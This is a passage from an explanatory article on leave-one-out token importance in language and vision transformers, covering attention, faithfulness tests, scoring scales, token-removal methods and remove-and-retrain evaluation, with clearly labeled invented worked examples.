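# Leave-one-out token importance in language and vision transformers

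## Tokens, attention and importance scores

Leave-one-out token importance is a method for finding which parts of an input a neural network's output depends on. For example, to find which words led a classifier to label a film review "negative", one removes a single word, runs the classifier again and measures how much the output changes, then puts the word back and repeats the process with the next word. The more the output changes, the higher the word's score, and a word whose removal changes nothing scores zero.

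*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) begins with a negative film review. The reviewer sat through the film wondering whether to leave or sleep, and concludes "what a waste of time". The paper's classifier scored the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Which word was responsible for that score depends on the classifier, so a reader's knowledge of English can't settle it. Most readers would guess "waste", and a heatmap of the classifier's attention weights, which are numbers inside the network, also highlights that word. Understanding how to test this guess requires knowing roughly what the network does with the review.

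### From text to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on lists of numbers (vectors), so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, the tokenizer of BERT, a language model from Google, splits "scrolling" into "scroll" and "ing", and marks "ing" as continuing a word (*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, 2020). Each token gets its own importance score, so a single word of the review may have two or three scores.

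Each token in the vocabulary has its own learned vector, its embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. The model also needs information about order, since "not bad, just good" and "not good, just bad" contain exactly the same tokens. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position. They built these position vectors from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, and got nearly identical results when they tried learned ones instead. In both cases, the network's input at each position is the sum of the token's embedding and the position vector. If a token is removed and later tokens move up, their input vectors change too.

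### One attention layer, worked through

The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention carries information from one position to another. The layer multiplies every token's current vector by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of each token $j$ and divides by the square root of the key's length in numbers. Call the result $s_{ij}$. The softmax function then turns these raw scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer uses the weights to average the value vectors:

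$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight: the share of the average that token $j$'s value vector receives when the layer updates token $i$.

In this example, the tokens are "what", "a" and "waste", and the layer is updating "waste". The raw scores and value vectors below are invented, and each vector has two numbers instead of the dozens in a real one.

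| Token | Raw score | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.00) |
| a | 2 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.07, 0.13) |
| waste | 1 | 0.245 | (−4, 2) | (−0.98, 0.49) |
| Sum | | 1.000 | | (−0.82, 0.62) |

The exponentials of the three scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the weights. The attention output for "waste" is the sum of the last column, (−0.82, 0.62).

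The token "a" gets two thirds of the attention but contributes almost nothing to the result, because its value vector is so short. The contribution of "waste" is about seven times as long, with a quarter of the weight. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that attention weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply, and describes several later measures that include it.

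A real layer performs this calculation several times in parallel, each time with different learned matrices. Each copy is called an attention head. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer and six layers in the part of their network that processes the source sentence. For a review of 50 tokens, each of these 48 heads has a 50-by-50 grid of weights, which makes 120,000 weights altogether. A transformer therefore has no single value for the attention on "waste". Anyone who wants one has to choose a layer and a head, or average over them, and justify the choice.

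The heads' results pass through one more learned matrix, and the layer adds them to the token's existing vector. This addition is the residual connection. If the vector for "waste" was (2, 1) before this step, it becomes (1.18, 1.62), leaving aside the extra matrix and some rescaling. Because the sum includes the old vector, a token can still affect the output from its own position even if every head gives it a weight near zero. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately and adds its result to the running total, and the next layer begins.

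### Labels and next tokens

A transformer's final-layer output depends on how the model was trained. BERT is a masked language model. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes its training procedure, which selects about 15% of the tokens at random and has the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. The procedure replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Training of this kind includes inputs with missing tokens, which is relevant when leave-one-out scoring later removes a token deliberately.

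To turn such a model into a classifier, developers put a special classification token at the front of every input. A small added component, the classification head, takes the final vector at that position and outputs one probability per label. This takes a single forward pass, or one run of the model from input to output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, contrasts this with models that write their answers token by token.

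Autoregressive language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, predict the next token from the ones before it. To prevent later tokens from affecting the prediction, the attention layers set the raw scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of exactly zero. In the three-token example, "what" could then attend only to itself. The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, and softmax converts the result into a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

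Importance scores are more awkward to define for an autoregressive model than for a classifier, though the difference is mostly practical. With a sentiment classifier, the obvious quantity to track is the probability of "negative". An autoregressive model outputs tens of thousands of probabilities at every step, and near-synonyms split the probability between them. One workaround is to ask the model whether the review is positive or negative and track the probability of a one-word reply, but free-form answers are harder to score.

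### Why attention looked like a ready-made explanation

Attention is older than the transformer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) added it to a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word after another. For each French word it produced, their system computed one weight for every word of the English source. They wrote that this weight "reflects the importance" of the source position, and they plotted the weights as grids, which looked right. For example, when the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight fell on "Area" for "zone", then on "Economic" for "économique" and "European" for "européenne", as French word order requires.

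Attention weights are appealing as importance scores because they are positive, they add up to one, there is one for each input word, and the model already computes them. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, as a side benefit, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". They also included pictures of attention heads that seemed to track grammar, including two that apparently linked "its" to what it referred to.

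Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace quote this as a summary of the common view, but the original sentence goes on to limit the claim to tasks in which outputs line up with inputs, such as translation and summarization. The restriction is sensible because in translation one can check whether the attention weight for a French word landed on its English counterpart. When a model labels a review "negative", the label has no counterpart in the text, so the heatmap can be checked only against a reader's sense of which words sound negative.

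Li and colleagues proposed erasing parts of the input, or of the network's internal vectors, and observing the effect on the output. A word's attention weight is measured at one point inside the model during an ordinary run, whereas erasing the word means running the whole model again on a changed input. Any change in the output then reflects the token's combined effect through all heads and residual connections.

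Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue against attention heatmaps on the grounds that attention weights show how much one step of the computation draws on each vector, but by then each vector may contain information from other tokens. The weight on position 40, for example, applies to all the information in the vector at that position, whichever tokens it came from. This was already true of the 2014 translation system, in which each word's vector contained information about the entire sentence, especially the words near it. Methods that follow the entire path from input to output, including token removal, avoid this problem.

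Bastings and Filippova limit their argument to developers who want to know which input tokens mattered for a prediction, and they consider it worthwhile to study what attention does inside a model. Not everyone accepted that attention fails even for the developer's purpose, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes the dispute as still unresolved in theory. Removal also has a limitation, because it shows what the model does with an altered input, and some work is needed to get from there to a claim about the original review.

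### Faithful and plausible explanations

An attribution method gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to an output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes these numbers as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, with one real number for each of the $n$ tokens. The numbers can be attention weights or leave-one-out scores. Other methods compute them from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input vectors, or from a simple model fitted to approximate the complicated one near a given input. These methods can produce different lists for the same review and classifier, so choosing among them requires a standard.

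The usual standard for an explanation is faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A heatmap with "waste" in dark red is highly plausible. But if the classifier had learned from its training data that reviews mentioning a number of minutes tend to be negative, and was relying on "15 minutes", a faithful heatmap would highlight "15 minutes" instead. That heatmap would look silly, but it would be more useful because it would show what the classifier relied on.

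Jacovi and Goldberg worry about what happens when people confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

They also imagine a heatmap system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust the model when the heatmap looked odd, yet every heatmap would be false. So neither human approval nor human performance can show that an explanation is faithful. People also can't judge faithfulness by eye, because if they knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation.

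This standard is hard to apply because nobody has a list of the true contributions to compare with. Sun calls faithfulness an open validation problem for this reason. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation loses information by simplifying the model, and that someone will therefore find inputs on which any given method goes wrong. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and looking for the models, tasks or kinds of input for which a method is faithful enough to use.

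### The erasure test

In practice, researchers rely on indirect checks instead. The most common one for token scores is the erasure test. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) traces it to work by Samek and colleagues in 2017. A heatmap ranks some tokens as more important than others. If the ranking is right, removing the top-ranked tokens should damage the model's output more than removing the same number of tokens at random.

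Suppose that a review has 50 tokens and the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.99. The tester removes the five tokens that the heatmap ranks highest, and the probability drops to 0.60. Removing five random tokens lowers it only to 0.97, averaged over many draws, so the ranking passes the test on this review. The tester then repeats the comparison with ten tokens, fifteen and so on, across a whole collection of reviews. The random draws are needed because almost any text gets harder to classify as words are removed, and a drop to 0.60 would mean little if random removal led to 0.62.

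A common variant of the test uses two measures. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses when the highlighted tokens are removed, and sufficiency measures how well the model's prediction is preserved when only those tokens remain. A heatmap can score well on one and badly on the other. For example, if it highlights only "waste" in a review that also contains "awful" and "boring", that word alone may be enough to keep the label at "negative", but removing it changes little because the other two remain.

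Bastings and Filippova point out that this test can mislead because a text with words removed may be unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because an important word is missing. The test also relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. They report that the field relies on this assumption but do not endorse it.

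Leave-one-out scores do not necessarily pass the erasure test, even though both involve removing tokens and observing the output. The scores come from removing one token at a time, with all the others in place, whereas the test removes the top five or ten together. In the review with three complaints, each complaint could score close to zero and rank near the bottom, although the label depends on the three of them jointly.

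## How a leave-one-out score is computed

To score one token, a researcher subtracts the model's output without that token from its output on the full input:

$$\text{score}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x$ is the full input, $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$, and $f$ is one number that the model outputs, such as the probability of "positive". The score is positive if the token raised that number and negative if it lowered it.

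The full input takes one forward pass and each removal takes another, so an input of $N$ tokens needs $N+1$ passes, or 51 for a 50-token review. Sorting the tokens by score gives the ranking.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses $f(x_{\setminus i})$ alone, without subtracting it from $f(x)$. Since $f(x)$ is the same for every token, leaving it out only reverses the ranking, so the most important token has the lowest value.

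### What it costs

Fifty-one passes through a small classifier take little computation, and a computer can run many of them at once because none depends on another's result. But a longer input needs more passes, and each pass also has more tokens to process. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) estimate that the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of pieces scored, so a prompt ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much computation.

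With an autoregressive model, software can avoid about half of this work. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so removing token 40 changes nothing at the first 39 positions, and the software can reuse the keys and values it stored there during the full pass. The scores stay the same apart from rounding. This does not work for a model like BERT, in which every position receives information from both sides. Reducing the work further requires approximation. For example, Liaw and colleagues estimate all the scores with a number of model calls that does not grow with the length of the prompt, if the model's output responds smoothly enough when tokens are partly suppressed.

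### A worked example

Suppose that a sentiment classifier gives the sentence "A dull but beautiful film" a 0.80 probability of being positive. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Removing "a" or "film" leaves the output at 0.80, so both words score zero. The other three words give these results:

| Word removed | Probability of "positive" | Score in probability | Score in log-probability | Score in log-odds |
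|---|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.16 | 2.48 |
| but | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| dull | 0.95 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −1.56 |

In the probability column, removing "beautiful" lowers the output by 55 percentage points, and removing "dull" raises it by 15. The word "but" has a positive score even though it expresses no opinion, perhaps because it leads the classifier to give more weight to the second adjective than to the first.

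The last column uses log-odds. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The full sentence has odds of 4 to 1. Removing "beautiful" lowers the odds to 1 to 3, a factor of 12, so the log-odds fall by 2.48. Removing "dull" raises the odds to 19 to 1, a factor of 4.75.

The words rank in the same order in all three columns, but the relative sizes of their effects differ. The effect of "beautiful" is 3.7 times that of "dull" in probability, 1.6 times in log-odds, and nearly 7 times in log-probability. The effect of "dull" is relatively larger in log-odds because removing the word moves the output close to certainty, where a small change in probability is a large change in log-odds.

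### Choosing a scale

According to *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed the log-odds version in 2008 for classifiers in general, under the name "weight of evidence". Its main advantage is that it still registers changes when a model is almost certain. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama-2, gives the example of a probability that moves between 99% and 99.9999%. The log-probability changes by only 0.01, but the log-odds change by 9.22. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports a related problem in methods that trace a model's outputs back to its training data, where log-probability can suppress the signal from confidently predicted tokens and log-odds restore it.

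Whether this sensitivity is useful depends on the question. A word that moves a classifier from 99% to 99.9999% has a real effect on the computation but doesn't change the label. Probability is the better scale for studying the decision, and log-odds are better for studying how the model weighs evidence. Log-probability is convenient when the output is a passage, because a passage's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues use the difference in log-probability to score the parts of a prompt, and *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) averages the same difference over the output tokens to score the steps of an AI agent's run.

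For one label and one input, switching between these three scales cannot change the signed ranking. Each scale is an increasing function of the probability, so the word whose removal leaves the lowest probability ranks first on all of them. The ranking can change if the researcher ranks words by absolute score instead. If removing "but" had lowered the probability to 0.60, "but" would have had an absolute score of 0.20 and outranked "dull", with 0.15. In log-odds, "dull" would have ranked higher, with 1.56 against 0.98 for "but".

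The raw logit, a label's score before softmax, is less reliable because a removal can lower a label's logit while raising its probability. For example, if the logits for "positive" and "negative" are 3 and 1, "positive" has a probability of 0.88. If removing a word changes the logits to 2 and −1, that probability rises to 0.95. The word's score is then 1 in logits, which suggests that it supported "positive", but −0.07 in probability, which suggests the opposite.

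Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much this choice matters for Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method. On 120 short questions, Nguyen ranked the prompt tokens by their effect on the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same output token. The rank correlations between the three lists were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical order. The lowest was between log-probability and probability, which always give the same ranking for signed leave-one-out scores. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and changing the scale multiplies the gradient at each point by a different amount. Leave-one-out scores avoid this problem because they compare only two outputs.

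### Choosing a label

The researcher must also decide which label's probability to track. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, use the label that the model predicted, whereas Li and colleagues use the correct one. The two labels are the same when the model is right. When a two-label classifier is wrong, switching from one label to the other changes the sign of every score and reverses the ranking, because the two probabilities add up to one. The words that led to the wrong prediction then rank highest if the researcher tracks the predicted label and lowest if the researcher tracks the correct one.

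A third option is to compare the model's entire output before and after the removal. Jain and Wallace use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the label probabilities:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \left| p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) \right|$$

With two labels, this distance is the size of the change in either probability, so "dull" scores 0.15. With more labels, it can detect effects that a single probability misses. If removing a word leaves "positive" at 0.6 but shifts 0.2 from "neutral" to "negative", the score for "positive" is zero but the distance is 0.2. The distance has no sign, so a heatmap based on it can't show whether a word raised or lowered a label's probability.

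Leave-one-out scores can also be computed for models that have no labels. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016) studies a network that turns a caption into a vector and uses the vector to find a matching picture. The paper's omission score measures how much the vector's direction changes when a word is removed. For one caption, the highest-scoring word was "pizza". The full caption retrieved a picture of a pizza on a plate, and the caption without "pizza" retrieved a picture of a dining table with dishes that looked like salad. The scores showed that this network depended mostly on nouns, while a companion network trained to predict the next word responded more evenly to all kinds of words.

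### Signed and absolute scores

Many researchers discard the sign of the score even when they have it. Madsen and colleagues note that papers often omit this detail, so readers have to check the code. In the film example, the signed ranking is "beautiful", "but", "dull", with the two neutral words between the last two. The absolute ranking is "beautiful", "dull", "but". The absolute ranking shows which words affected the output most, but only the signed ranking shows which ones supported it.

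The difference between the signed and absolute rankings is large in an erasure test. Madsen and colleagues ran one on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which they had trained to cope with masked tokens. They masked the top-ranked tenth of the tokens, recomputed the scores, masked another tenth and continued until every token was masked. On a film-review dataset, masking by the signed ranking lowered accuracy by 51.6 percentage points more than random masking did, averaged over the whole process. Masking by the absolute ranking lowered it by 16.6 points more than random masking. On a reading task, the figures were 40.2 for the signed ranking and 28.5 for the absolute ranking.

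Part of this gap comes from how the test works. An absolute ranking would remove "dull" early, making the film example more positive and undoing some of the damage. A signed ranking removes the support for a label and keeps all the evidence against it, so it can push the model into predicting the opposite label. Accuracy then falls below what the model would get with no words at all. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair for this reason and leave the judgment to the reader. Still, the result shows that two papers can both report "leave-one-out" rankings that differ greatly in quality.

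### Word pieces and whole words

Tokens are often fragments of words, and a fragment's score can be hard to interpret. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able". Removing "un" leaves "watchable", which changes the meaning from negative to mildly positive, so "un" gets a large score. Removing "able" leaves "unwatch", and it is unclear what the classifier's response to that would mean.

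To score the whole word, one can remove all three pieces together in one pass rather than separately in three. Adding up the three separate scores generally gives a different number, because each of those scores comes from a text that still contains the other two pieces. Larger units can be scored the same way. The method of Liaw and colleagues accepts any division of the tokens into groups, and Liu and colleagues score sentences and paragraphs.

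### Erasing words from recurrent networks

Li and colleagues worked with whole words and a relative score. They started from the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct label, and measured how much it grew as a fraction of its original size. For a word $w$, they averaged this over the set $E$ of test examples that contain it:

$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{\ell(e_{\setminus w}) - \ell(e)}{\ell(e)}, \qquad \ell(e) = -\log P(\text{correct label} \mid e)$$

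The paper prints the two terms of the numerator in the opposite order. This appears to be a mistake, because no score could then exceed 1, but the paper's tables list scores as high as 104. In the film example, if "positive" is correct, the loss is 0.22 and rises to 1.39 without "beautiful". The score for "beautiful" is therefore 5.2, while the score for "dull" is −0.77.

Li and colleagues applied this to three models trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews, labeled on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The first was a standard recurrent network. The second was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control which information it keeps. The third was a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions.

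| Model | Accuracy | Highest-ranked words | "waste" | "disaster" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recurrent | 45.3% | pathetic (8.3), dreadful (6.2), brilliant (5.6) | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| LSTM | 50.1% | masterpiece (32), dreadful (32), sweetest (14) | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 52.6% | masterpiece (104), sweetest (47), dreadful (44) | 4.6 | 3.7 |

None of these models was a transformer, so the results don't show which words a transformer would depend on. The method works on transformers unchanged, because it requires only an output probability.

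The rankings look sensible, since nearly all the top words express strong opinions. Li and colleagues also concluded that the more accurate models were more sensitive to such words, presumably because of their gates. This second conclusion is less secure because the formula divides by the original loss, which inflates the scores of a confident model. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.35 gives a score of about 103, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.35 gives 3.7. Some of the difference between the models may therefore reflect how confident each one was initially.

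The negative scores were more useful for finding mistakes. A negative score means that the model did better without the word, and the lowest possible value is −1, when erasing the word eliminates the loss. The lowest score for the bidirectional LSTM was −0.90, for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence the dataset labels negative. Erasing that word removed 90% of the loss, equivalent to raising the probability of the correct label from 0.10 to 0.79. The model had apparently responded to the praise for the actress and missed the complaint about the film.

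Li and colleagues found several patterns among these errors. Some sentences use an emotional word to describe the plot or the audience instead of the film's quality. Others reverse a word's usual meaning, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where "bonehead" scored −0.82 although the label is very positive. "Enjoying" scored −0.81 in a negative review whose writer kept thinking "i should be enjoying this". In each case the model gave the word its ordinary sentiment. Listing the most negative scores made it possible to find these failures without reading the whole test set.

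Single-word scores give little information about phrases, so Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Their hotel reviews averaged 120 words, and a text of that length has more than $10^{36}$ possible subsets of words, far too many to try, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to choose which words to delete. This model received a reward only if the label changed, and the reward shrank with each extra word deleted. It often deleted phrases about the aspect of the hotel under review, such as its rooms or service.

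### What the score guarantees

A leave-one-out score depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if they differ internally. Someone without access to a model's weights can also compute the scores, as long as the provider returns probabilities.

Some attribution methods can give different scores to networks that always produce the same output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. One network multiplies the first two numbers and then the third, while another multiplies the last two first. LRP works backward from the output, splitting it equally at each multiplication. This gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12 in the first network and 12, 6 and 6 in the second. Setting any one input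 to zero reduces the product to zero, so each input has a leave-one-out score of 24 in both networks.

Those three scores add up to 72, three times the output, so leave-one-out scores are not shares of a total. Shapley values, which average a token's effect over all the orders in which the tokens could be added, do add up to the total. Leave-one-out scores do have a plain meaning, since a score of 0.55 for "beautiful" means the probability is 55 percentage points lower without the word. Jain and Wallace compared attention with leave-one-out scores partly because those scores have "known semantics", though they did not consider them a sufficient explanation of a model.

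Two networks are guaranteed to have the same leave-one-out scores only if they agree on the shortened inputs as well as the original ones. Two classifiers can give the same output for every review a person would write and still produce different scores, because they respond differently to shortened inputs such as "A dull but film".

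## What removing a token from a text means

A transformer has no input that represents a missing token. To run a classifier on "A dull but beautiful film" without "beautiful", a researcher has to give it a different list of vectors. There are five common ways to build that list, and they can give different scores to the same word in the same model.

### Five removal methods

| Method | What the classifier receives | What the score measures |
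|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | "A dull but film" | The effect of the word being in the text at all |
| Insert a mask token | "A dull but ___ film", where the blank is the mask token | The effect of knowing which word stands there |
| Hide the position | All five words, but no other token can attend to the fourth | The effect of the information that other tokens take from that position |
| Zero the embedding | Five positions, with zeros in place of the fourth word's embedding | The effect of the word's content, apart from its place |
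| Substitute likely words | "A dull but good film", "A dull but short film" and so on, averaged | The effect of this word compared with the words that usually stand there |

Deletion is the simplest method and works with any model that accepts text. But it moves every later token forward, so "film" goes from fifth place to fourth and gets a different position vector, which may cause part of the change in output. Deletion also shortens the text, and length can be a clue to the label. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) uses mask tokens instead for this reason.

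Replacing a token with a mask token preserves the text's length and the positions of the other tokens, but the mask has its own learned vector, which the other tokens attend to. A model trained to fill in blanks may also predict from "dull but" that the missing word is a compliment, in which case the score for "beautiful" will be small. Many autoregressive models have no mask token.

Hiding a position means setting the attention weights on it to zero, as *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) describes. Nothing from "beautiful" then reaches the other words, and "film" keeps position 5. This creates an artifact, because the remaining words have positions 1, 2, 3 and 5, and ordinary training text never contains such a gap.

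Zeroing a token's embedding affects attention differently from hiding the token. Suppose we remove "a" from the three tokens "what", "a" and "waste", which have the same invented raw scores (0, 2 and 1) and value vectors as before. Hiding "a" sets its raw score to minus infinity. Zeroing its embedding makes its key and value zero, assuming the layer only multiplies the embedding by matrices and adds nothing. Its raw score is then 0, which softmax still turns into a positive weight.

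| Treatment of "a" | Weights on "what", "a", "waste" | Attention output for "waste" |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.090, 0.665, 0.245 | (−0.82, 0.62) |
| Hidden | 0.269, 0, 0.731 | (−2.66, 1.46) |
| Zeroed, weights recomputed | 0.212, 0.212, 0.576 | (−2.09, 1.15) |
| Zeroed, original weights kept | 0.090, 0.665, 0.245 | (−0.89, 0.49) |

The value vector of "a" added almost nothing to the output, but removing the token more than doubles the output's length in two of the three cases, because "waste" receives the attention that had gone to "a". *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) separates these two effects. With "dynamic routing", the model recomputes its attention weights after the removal, while with "fixed routing" it keeps the weights from the original text, so that mainly the token's own content is missing.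 An ordinary leave-one-out score uses recomputed weights, so it includes both effects.

The fifth method avoids blanks altogether. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) masks the word, has BERT give a probability to each word that could fill the gap, and averages the classifier's output over those words:

$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{w} p(y \mid w, x_{\setminus i})\; p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

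Here $w$ runs over the vocabulary, and the method skips words below a set probability to save time. Suppose that BERT assigns probability 0.4 to "good", 0.3 to "funny" and 0.3 to "short", and that the classifier's probabilities of "positive" for the three sentences are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.30. The average weighted by BERT's probabilities is 0.60. The full sentence had 0.80, so "beautiful" scores 0.20, whereas deleting it gave 0.55.

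Both numbers are correct. After "dull but", a reader already expects something favorable, and the substitution score measures only what "beautiful" adds to that expectation. Computing it requires one forward pass for every candidate word, and the result depends on BERT as well as on the classifier.

### Lost information and odd inputs

Most removals produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those the model was trained on. The score then combines the effect of the missing information with the effect of the unfamiliar input. Suppose that any mask token lowers a classifier's probability of "positive" by 0.05, whatever word it covers. Every score then rises by 0.05. The ranking stays the same, but "film" appears to support the label when it has no effect. If the drop also depends on the mask token's position, the ranking can change too.

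Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this reaction can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value, their image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, so most of the drop came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images. Removing one word from a review is a far milder change, but an erasure test goes on to remove half the text or more.

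Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs strengthening. They point out that, for a particular trained model, replacing part of the input undoubtedly caused the change in output, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model. Their own objection is that the resulting scores depend on factors that people do not expect to affect an explanation.

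They imagine a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and training settings. Suppose two training runs both give the word "decent" a 0.7 probability of being positive, but give the mask token 0.5 and 0.8. Subtracting the mask token's probability from the word's gives "decent" a score of 0.2 in the first run and −0.1 in the second, though both classifiers learned the same thing about the word.

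Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something other than what people take them to convey. Their remedy is to train the model on damaged inputs as well as intact ones. They add to each batch a copy of every text that has the original label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets and made the models much more robust to removals.

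### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues had proposed a more drastic solution, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model and compute importance scores for every example in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of each example with an uninformative value, and repeat for larger percentages.
3. Train new models from scratch on each damaged training set.
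4. Measure their accuracy on the equally damaged test set, and compare it with the accuracy after random removal.

If the retrained models do worse than after random removal, the top-ranked features carried useful information. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked those four last, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all twelve useless features.

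Text often repeats information, which can make this procedure misjudge a ranking. Madsen, Meade and colleagues give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A ranking might put "great" first and "movie" second. With both masked, a retrained model can still predict the sentiment from "liked", so accuracy stays high and the ranking wrongly appears poor. Their Recursive ROAR recomputes the scores with the retrained model after each step. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" near the top, so that the next step masks it too.

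They applied this to four methods (attention weights and three based on gradients) on eight datasets, and none was consistently best. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients did best on IMDB film reviews and worst on all three artificial question-answering tasks from bAbI. On a dataset of health records with many repetitions, plain gradients beat random removal only in the recursive version of the test.

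Retraining has three faults of its own. One is that it takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 damaged datasets to compare 18 ranking methods, and averaged each accuracy measurement over five newly trained networks.

Retraining can also leak the labels. Researchers usually compute the scores for the correct label, so "bad" ranks high in negative reviews and may rank low in positive ones. Masking by rank then removes "bad" mostly from negative reviews. A retrained model can learn that a review still containing "bad" is probably positive, so its accuracy rises as more tokens are masked. Madsen, Meade and colleagues saw such a rise for RoBERTa on one of the bAbI tasks at around 60% masking. They argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

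ROAR's most serious fault, for anyone who wants to explain a particular classifier, is that it evaluates retrained models instead of that classifier. These have the same architecture but different weights, and they may rely on words that the original ignored. Madsen, Meade and colleagues accept that their results describe an architecture on a task and not any single trained model.

A good ROAR result may not show that a ranking contains information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred importance maps for images before running the test. Blurring cannot add information about the classifier, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because blurred maps remove solid patches, and removing these destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. They tested only images, so it is unclear how far text rankings share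 this problem.

### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues returned to the problem in 2024, in the paper that compared signed and absolute rankings. They wanted to test the same model that people would use, without retraining it for each ranking. Their solution resembles Hase and colleagues' but covers every amount of removal, from no tokens to all of them.

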